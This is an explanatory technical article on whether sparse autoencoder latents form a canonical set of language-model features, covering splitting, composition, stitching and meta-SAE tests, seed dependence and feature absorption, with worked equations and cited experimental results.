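# Whether sparse autoencoder features are canonical: splitting, absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

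## What canonical features would be, and how features split

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. An SAE produces a long list of candidate parts. One may respond to Arabic script, another to the Golden Gate Bridge. Some researchers hoped that a good enough list would be the one complete set of indivisible units from which the network builds its representations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a set canonical in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They doubt that SAEs find one and are unsure whether one exists.

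### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it computes an activation vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the very small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023), a single neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire.

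The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this is French". Suppose each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and a token's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions, but a readout along one then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If features are rare, interference matters little because two overlapping features seldom occur together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest case, in which two features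 share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular feature directions produce them when rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model's prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. This is partly why Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed ordinary models after training.

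Cammarata disputes this diagnosis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire presented as a working hypothesis, and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, to architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. If that carries over to language models, there is less need for a second network to untangle the first, but it would still be unclear whether the second network's list of features is canonical.

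### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

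Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $D$ numbers in it. The index $i$ runs over the $F$ entries of the SAE's dictionary, where $F$ is normally far larger than $D$. Each entry has its own encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and threshold term $b_i$, both learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so entry $i$ stays silent unless $\mathbf{x}$ reaches far enough along $\mathbf{w}_i$. The decoder then forms

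$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that entry $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

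The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the size of each active entry's contribution and multiplies the total by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. The penalty includes $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and $\mathbf{d}_i$ long.

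With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and the sparsity penalty picks one by requiring that few entries be active. Researchers report the average number of active entries per input as L0 and the total number of entries as the dictionary size or width, both of which depend on choices the researcher makes.

Both Anthropic papers call the entries of the dictionary "features", but the neutral word is "latent". A latent is something the SAE learned, made up of an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction, while a feature is something the model represents. The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction at a low penalty, so the claim that a latent matches a feature is a hypothesis that must be tested for each latent. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether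 features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is *unique* (no variant set would do as well), *complete* (it leaves out nothing that the network represents) and *atomic* (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Each property is useful in a different way to someone who wants to list everything a model represents. Uniqueness means that two teams working separately end up with the same list, so a finding is about the model and not about one training run. Completeness means that an auditor who finds no latent for some dangerous kind of knowledge can conclude that the model does not represent it. Atomicity means that no entry combines two parts that the network uses separately elsewhere, so explanations don't need to be broken down further. The underlying reason for wanting such a list, according to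 Bricken and colleagues, is that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with model size, and they see no way to search or enumerate it without components that people can understand one at a time.

A list of features can have some of these properties without the others. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Both lists cover every coloured shape, but the larger one is not atomic, because "blue square" combines a colour and a shape. The three colour latents alone would be atomic but incomplete. A list can also be complete without being unique. If a network used a two-dimensional plane in which no axis was special, any pair of perpendicular directions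 would cover it equally well. Conversely, a training method might return the same incomplete list every time.

The example also shows that the SAE's loss can favor a combined latent over atomic ones when the dictionary has room for it. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent reconstructs the same vector, whose length is √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

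### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They found that clusters of narrower latents replaced single latents as the SAEs grew, and called this feature splitting.

Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. With 4,096 latents there are three, which together fire on about the same tokens, and with 16,384 there are many more. Of the three, one fires preferentially on letters and another on digits. This split makes sense given how the text is tokenized. Two digits in a row would normally have been a single token, so a lone digit is evidence that a non-digit comes next, and the digit latent gives digits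 much less support as the next token. The third fires most strongly on base64 encodings of ordinary readable text, a distinction the researchers had not looked for and found only by decoding its strongest examples. Narrower latents also affect the model's predictions differently. One for "the" in mathematical prose supports generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer one for machine-learning prose supports "dataset" and "classifier".

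Bricken and colleagues conjectured from cases like these that there is "some idealized set of features" that an SAE would return if its dictionary had no size limit. These "true features" would come in tight groups of similar directions, and a dictionary too small to hold them all would return coarser latents that cover roughly the same directions. If so, dictionary size matters less than it might seem, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one.

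Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model, using dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They trained on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, halfway through the model. Splitting appeared again, with one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary becoming two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But both larger dictionaries also held latents that did not appear to have split from any in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart there.

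Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in even the largest dictionary. Whether a concept got its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents, meaning those that still fire. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. By that rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

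The borough result is good evidence that the dictionary is incomplete as a list of *concepts*, but weaker evidence about canonical units. The search covered only the five latents that fired most strongly on each name, so it could miss others. More importantly, Templeton and colleagues note that several latents can specify a concept jointly. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. If a borough is a compound like this, a list of atomic units should not have an entry for it.

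### Does splitting rule out a canonical set?

Splitting alone does not show that features are not canonical, even though the list of latents changes with the dictionary size the researcher picks. If every coarse latent divided cleanly, with all its cases shared out among its successors, a larger dictionary would only have higher resolution. The finest level, or the whole tree, could still be the one correct inventory. Under the true-features conjecture, latents split but a canonical set still exists.

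Bricken and colleagues (2023) found the refinement "more complex than a tree", with latents at one dictionary size both splitting and merging to form those at the next. This is stronger evidence against a tidy hierarchy than against a fixed finest set of features, since two coarse dictionaries could group the same fine units differently.

The loss poses a more serious difficulty for a literal reading of the conjecture. The sum of the lengths of several vectors is never less than the length of their sum, so a single latent pointing straight at a given reconstruction has the lowest possible penalty. With an unlimited dictionary and an encoder able to tell every vector apart, the lowest-penalty solution would be one latent per distinct activation vector, which would catalogue the inputs without decomposing them. Real SAEs stop well short of this because their dictionaries are finite and each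 latent has only a simple linear threshold to work with. The point at which splitting stops may therefore depend on the SAE as well as the model.

Splitting therefore leaves open whether features are canonical. More direct evidence has to come from other tests. Leask and colleagues use stitching to test whether a larger dictionary's extra latents carry new information, and meta-SAEs to test whether its latents divide further. Another test is whether a general latent still fires on all its cases once narrower ones exist.

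### Canonical for what purpose?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to the whole way of proceeding. Researchers, Leask and colleagues among them, list properties such as atomicity, uniqueness and completeness without first saying what the latents are for, and so cannot say why these properties are the right ones. Zhang and Wang start from a use, which is explanation. To explain an output one assigns credit for it to some set of units, and the explanation means something only if a person can tell what each unit stands for. The token "Socrates" in a syllogism fails as a unit because credit given to it might refer to the name, the logical variable or merely the capital letter. From the requirement that units and concepts match one to one, and that a person can take in the result, they derive five criteria:

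- **Non-redundancy:** no two latents for the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every relevant concept has a latent.
- **Monosemanticity:** no latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- **No dead units:** every latent gets used.
- **Per-input sparsity:** few latents are active at once, since no one can follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

The list no longer includes uniqueness, and a unit now counts as atomic if the explanation does not divide it further, whether or not the network does. The eleven San Francisco latents would then be redundant for an explanation that needs only the city, but correct for one that needs its districts.

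This is an improvement for anyone using SAEs to explain particular outputs, and it shows patterns that a plain average over latents would hide. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. But the scheme relies on an ideal number of concepts for each layer and gives no way to determine that number from the model. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody can observe an open-ended language model's full set of concepts, so evidence of monosemanticity depends on the chosen level of detail. The objection is also weaker against the original goal, a full inventory of what a model represents, than against vague claims about quality. That goal is a specific purpose, and it directly requires at least completeness.

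That ambition is no longer the main focus of interpretability research at Anthropic, where much of this work began. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main goal used to be to work out completely how neural networks operate, through a long-term programme of breaking them into readable parts and tracing how those parts together produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has shifted to research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour and a concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on reading their output. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for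 Interpretability*, described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. One of Anthropic's newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, uses no dictionary. It turns an activation vector into ordinary text and then tries to rebuild the vector from that text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

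## Tests of completeness, atomicity and uniqueness

### Completeness: moving latents between SAEs

If the extra latents in a larger SAE only divide the same information more finely, adding them to a smaller SAE should not improve its reconstructions. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they called SAE stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so researchers can move a latent, with its encoder and decoder weights, from one SAE to another for the same activations. Leask and colleagues did this with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries that double in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They repeated the test on two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

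Leask and colleagues add one latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768 and measure the squared reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplied something the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already covered that direction and the stitched SAE counts it twice. There are too many combinations to test them all, so they sort the latents by comparing each decoder direction in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one and keeping the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a latent novel if this number is below 0.7 (0.4 on Gemma) and a reconstruction latent if it is above.

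By this rule 657 of the 1,536 latents are novel, about 43%. An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask (2024), *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives 35% in its summary but the same count of 657 further down. It also reports what each latent does to the error when added alone:

| Kind of latent | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

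One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE does noticeably worse on the tokens where it fires. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cuts its error by almost 10%.

Adding reconstruction latents mostly makes reconstruction worse, so Leask and colleagues swap them in instead. They link every pair of latents across the two SAEs whose similarity exceeds the threshold, then replace all of the smaller SAE's latents in each connected group with all of the larger SAE's. These swaps almost always lower L0, but their effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues say in one place that the swaps lower the error on average and in another that they generally raise it. Bussmann and Leask found that most individual swaps raise it.

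The 43% depends on the similarity threshold, which Bussmann and Leask say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Judged by their effect on the error instead, 909 of the 1,536 latents (59%) improve the smaller SAE. The threshold can also count too many latents as novel. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. The error measurements mostly rule this out for this pair of SAEs, since 628 of the 657 novel latents lower the error. Between larger dictionaries, where combined latents may be more common, a count based on similarity alone could overstate how much is new.

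Stitching therefore gives good evidence that the smaller SAE in each pair is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that every SAE must be. On GPT-2 the error falls with each doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 at the smallest size to 1.14 at the largest, but the last doubling removes only 0.07. These numbers are compatible with either a finite list of features that 98,304 latents do not exhaust or an infinite one. The conjecture that SAEs find true features was always about very large SAEs, which Leask and colleagues acknowledge they did not study.

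### Atomicity: why an SAE might combine features

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE. Splitting alone would not produce this, because each narrow latent would then come from one broad latent. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign of feature composition, in which one latent represents a combination of independent features.

The coloured shapes example shows why training might favour composition, since a single "blue square" latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than separate latents for blue and square. But combined latents take up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so composition should become more common as dictionaries grow. This is a reason to doubt that larger SAEs get closer to atomic features.

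However, the example assumes that every colour and shape is present at the same strength. Let "blue" have strength $a$ and "square" strength $b$, along perpendicular directions. Two separate latents can reconstruct the vector exactly, with a penalty of $\lambda(a+b)$. A single latent pointing halfway between them has a penalty of only $\lambda(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, but it leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes in both cases, the combined latent wins only if

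$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2} < 0.29\,\lambda\,(a+b)$$

So composition is useful when the two strengths rise and fall together, or when the sparsity penalty is heavy. If the strengths vary independently, the combined latent is often a poor fit.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes a more general argument of this kind. It compares an SAE to a person building a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and would have been better off with "tree" and "sidewalk". On this view, composed latents are "molecules" that appear when a dictionary is too small or the researcher forces it to be too sparse, and they should break up in larger dictionaries with a suitable sparsity setting.

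That is nearly the opposite of what Leask and colleagues predict, but the two groups scaled their SAEs differently. In the GPT-2 SAEs, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew from 512 to 131,072 latents. They also used text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, so the results are hard to compare directly. One of their molecules is a latent in a 4,096-latent SAE that fires on both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the 131,072-latent SAE. But Peng and colleagues use the largest SAE's latents as proxies for the atoms, so the example cannot show that those latents are indivisible.

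### Atomicity: the meta-SAE

To test directly whether latents are made of smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructs each direction from about four of them on average. Because it has far fewer meta-latents than there are directions, it cannot memorise each direction separately and has to learn parts that many of them share.

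The parts often make sense. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test this more widely, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose which of five latent descriptions matched the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match of topic was often enough. The task would have been harder with similar options, such as Max Planck for Einstein.

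Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. The doubtful part of their argument is the inference that a latent is not atomic because its direction is roughly a sum of other directions.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Suppose GPT-2 has a separate direction for Einstein and, whenever he comes up, also represents that he is German and a scientist. An SAE latent for Einstein could easily contain some of all three directions. A meta-SAE would then find the German and scientist directions and leave much of the Einstein direction unexplained. If GPT-2 had no separate direction for Einstein, a good enough meta-SAE should explain nearly all the variance. The 55% figure is compatible with both cases, because a small meta-SAE with four active entries would leave some variance unexplained in either.

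There is also some freedom in how an SAE divides a vector between a general latent and a specific one. Let $\mathbf{a}_p$ be the direction of a parent feature such as "scientist", $\mathbf{a}_c$ that of a child feature such as "Einstein", and $z_p$ and $z_c$ their strengths. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $t \geq 0$

$$z_p\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + t z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - t\,\mathbf{a}_p)$$

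Both sides are the same vector, and both latents still fire on the same inputs because the parent is present whenever the child is. Only the child's direction has changed. How much "scientist" a meta-SAE finds in "Einstein" may therefore depend partly on which direction the first SAE happened to learn for the child.

The training objective can also push general features into specific latents. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives constraints that the latents of an optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy. One is that no latent is active only when some other latent is active. An Einstein latent that always fired alongside a scientist latent would break this rule. One way to satisfy it is to add the scientist direction to the Einstein latent and keep the scientist latent inactive whenever the Einstein latent fires. The Einstein latent would then decompose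 whether or not the model has an Einstein feature.

There is little reason to treat the meta-latents as the real atoms either. The meta-SAE is a sparse dictionary whose size the researchers picked, and its training also favors combining concepts. Its directions are similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with the nearest ordinary ones reduces accuracy only slightly. Some of the parts also look more like associations than constituents. For example, the latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

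Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts the diagnosis in general but grants that Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element". Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalised the SAE when the meta-SAE could easily rebuild the SAE's decoder directions. Some mixed latents split, such as one for the word "too", which became one latent for "too hot" and another for "me too". At the best setting, latents fired together slightly less often than in an ordinary SAE (a 7.5% drop in the average correlation), descriptions of them became somewhat more accurate, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. At the heaviest penalty, the error rose by 13–20% and latents fired together more often. Levinson suggests that this penalty separated directions even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data. If that is right, two distinct features can share part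 of a direction, and a successful decomposition does not prove that either one is a compound.

The meta-SAE still shows that a wide SAE is not just a list of unrelated directions. Showing that Einstein is a compound for GPT-2 would require evidence that the network uses the parts separately in its computation, which decoder geometry cannot provide.

### Uniqueness: changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. If SAEs find the single correct set of features, the seed should hardly affect which features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data and changing only the seed.

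An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so the latents of the two SAEs must first be matched. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents were hard to interpret, but not all. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had no close counterpart under another seed.

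Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. But their low overlap figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the sum of activation sizes, overlapped more. That helps explain why Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents matched between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Leask and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. Among TopK SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher with longer training.

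When a latent fails to reappear in another SAE, that SAE may have missed that part of activation space or covered it with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs.

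Stable latents, which depend least on the seed, affect the model's output more than unstable ones, at least in the setup Gerasimov and colleagues tested. They switched off random sets of each kind and measured the damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Because unstable latents fire less often, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, but losing the stable latents still did far more damage. Unstable latents also tend to respond to surface patterns, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and constructions like "so as to".

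The directions of the unstable latents change from seed to seed, but together they cover much the same region of activation space, and the main directions of that region in one SAE describe it well in the others. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic case with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because different SAEs divided the plane differently.

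The synthetic case also exposes a gap in the argument that disagreement between seeds rules out canonical features. The data had a correct list of 100 features, and the SAEs still disagreed about 20 of them. Such disagreement shows that the method does not determine a unique answer, which is a problem for anyone using a single SAE as an inventory, but it does not show that the model has no canonical set of features.

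It is unclear how far the synthetic case carries over to GPT-2. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and the effective dimension is roughly 60% of that for unstable latents and 80% for stable ones. A region of about 450 dimensions is very different from a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism produces every unstable latent. More training does not remove the problem, since the unstable share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. L1 training nearly removes it, with 0.3% of latents unstable and 81% stable, but those SAEs explain 83% of the variance in the activations, while comparable TopK SAEs explain 89%.

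Stability does not make a latent canonical, since SAEs with the same objective could all learn the same composed latent. But it is evidence that the latent reflects something in the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### Why theory gives no guarantee

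Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to the many local minima in the SAE's loss, which allow training runs to converge to different solutions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that the encoders can differ even if every run learns the same decoder directions. For some dictionaries, any encoder that reaches a given accuracy has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

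Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their latents:

- Both reconstruct almost every input with low error.
- Latents that the data bring together have directions close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and at varied strengths.

Agreement between runs increases as the reconstructions get closer to perfect. On synthetic data, two runs of a modified SAE designed around these conditions agreed on 99.7% of the latents that either activated. On Pythia 160M, the same design reached only 37.5%, slightly below an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training, rather than the encoder's design, is now the main obstacle.

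The condition on combinations requires that, for each latent, some two inputs share only that latent. This may fail in language however good the training is, because any text about jazz is also about music. If "music" and "jazz" each had a latent that fired on every text about its topic, any two texts that shared the jazz latent would also share the music latent, and the guarantee would not apply.

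## Feature absorption

An SAE's music latent can fail to fire on texts about jazz, while its jazz latent adds the music direction as well as its own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for this. Absorption is more of a problem than splitting for anyone who wants a canonical list of features, because the music latent still appears to represent music in general even though it misses jazz.

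### How absorption differs from splitting and composition

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define both splitting and absorption by the sets of inputs on which latents fire. Suppose a broad latent in a small SAE fires on the set $N$, and narrower latents in a larger SAE fire on $N_1, \dots, N_r$. The broad latent has split if

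$$N \approx N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_r \quad\text{and}\quad N_j \cap N_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The narrower latents together cover what the broad one covered, with little overlap. Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The two can be combined to detect tokens that start with the letter in either case.

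For absorption, let $C_p$ be the inputs that contain a parent concept, $C_c$ the smaller set inside it that contains a child concept, and $N_p$ the inputs on which the parent's latent fires. Absorption occurs when

$$\mu(C_c \setminus N_p) > 0$$

where $\mu$ measures the share of the data. In words, the parent's latent misses some of the child's cases. This condition concerns only when latents fire, so it would also count a parent latent whose threshold was simply too high. Chanin and colleagues require something more, which is that a more specific latent supplies the missing parent direction.

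Composition joins features that occur independently, such as "blue" and "square", whereas in absorption one feature implies the other, and the general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

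Chanin and colleagues built a toy dataset with four features, each a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space and all perpendicular to one another. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed one thing, making one of the rare features (the child) occur only when the common one (the parent) was present. The SAE now learned this for the pair:

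| Latent | Fires when | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The parent is present without the child | Parent |
| Child | The child is present | Parent and child combined |

Separate latents and absorption both reconstruct every input perfectly, but training favors absorption because its expected sparsity penalty is lower. With separate latents, the parent's fires at strength 1 on 25% of inputs and the child's at strength 1 on 5%, so the penalty, leaving out the weight $\lambda$, is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 20% of inputs where the parent appears alone. On the other 5%, a single latent reconstructs the sum of two perpendicular directions, which has length √2, so it fires at that strength. The penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.27.

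This is stronger evidence against using SAEs to find canonical units than splitting is. The data had a correct list of four atomic features, the SAE had exactly four latents, and nothing was in superposition, but the training objective still favoured a different list.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the penalty falls steadily along a path from one solution to the other. Let $\mathbf{a}_p$ and $\mathbf{a}_c$ be the parent and child directions, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder and decoder directions are

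$$\mathbf{w}_p = \mathbf{a}_p - \delta\,\mathbf{a}_c, \quad \mathbf{d}_p = \mathbf{a}_p, \qquad \mathbf{w}_c = \mathbf{a}_c, \quad \mathbf{d}_c = \mathbf{a}_c + \delta\,\mathbf{a}_p$$

When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{a}_p + \mathbf{a}_c + \delta\,\mathbf{a}_p$, which equals $\mathbf{a}_p + \mathbf{a}_c$ whatever $\delta$ is. If both features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of activations is

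$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls as $\delta$ rises, provided the child ever occurs. In the toy setting it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. The saving is larger than in the calculation above because the proof does not charge for the growing length of $\mathbf{d}_c$. Charging for it replaces $2-\delta$ with $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls all the way, from 2 to √2.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one family of solutions, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs. This gap in the proof is easy to close for the parent and child alone, because no exact reconstruction can have a penalty lower than the length of the input, and full absorption always reaches that minimum.

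Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption partial. A child latent that has absorbed its parent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the SAE has to correct for changes in the features' relative strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent made this correction by firing weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty. It also occurred in a batch TopK SAE, which instead limits the average number of active latents, because using one latent for two features allows another latent to be active.

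### The "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a concept with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activation vector. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

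In one SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S words it catches), is 0.81 out of a possible 1. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

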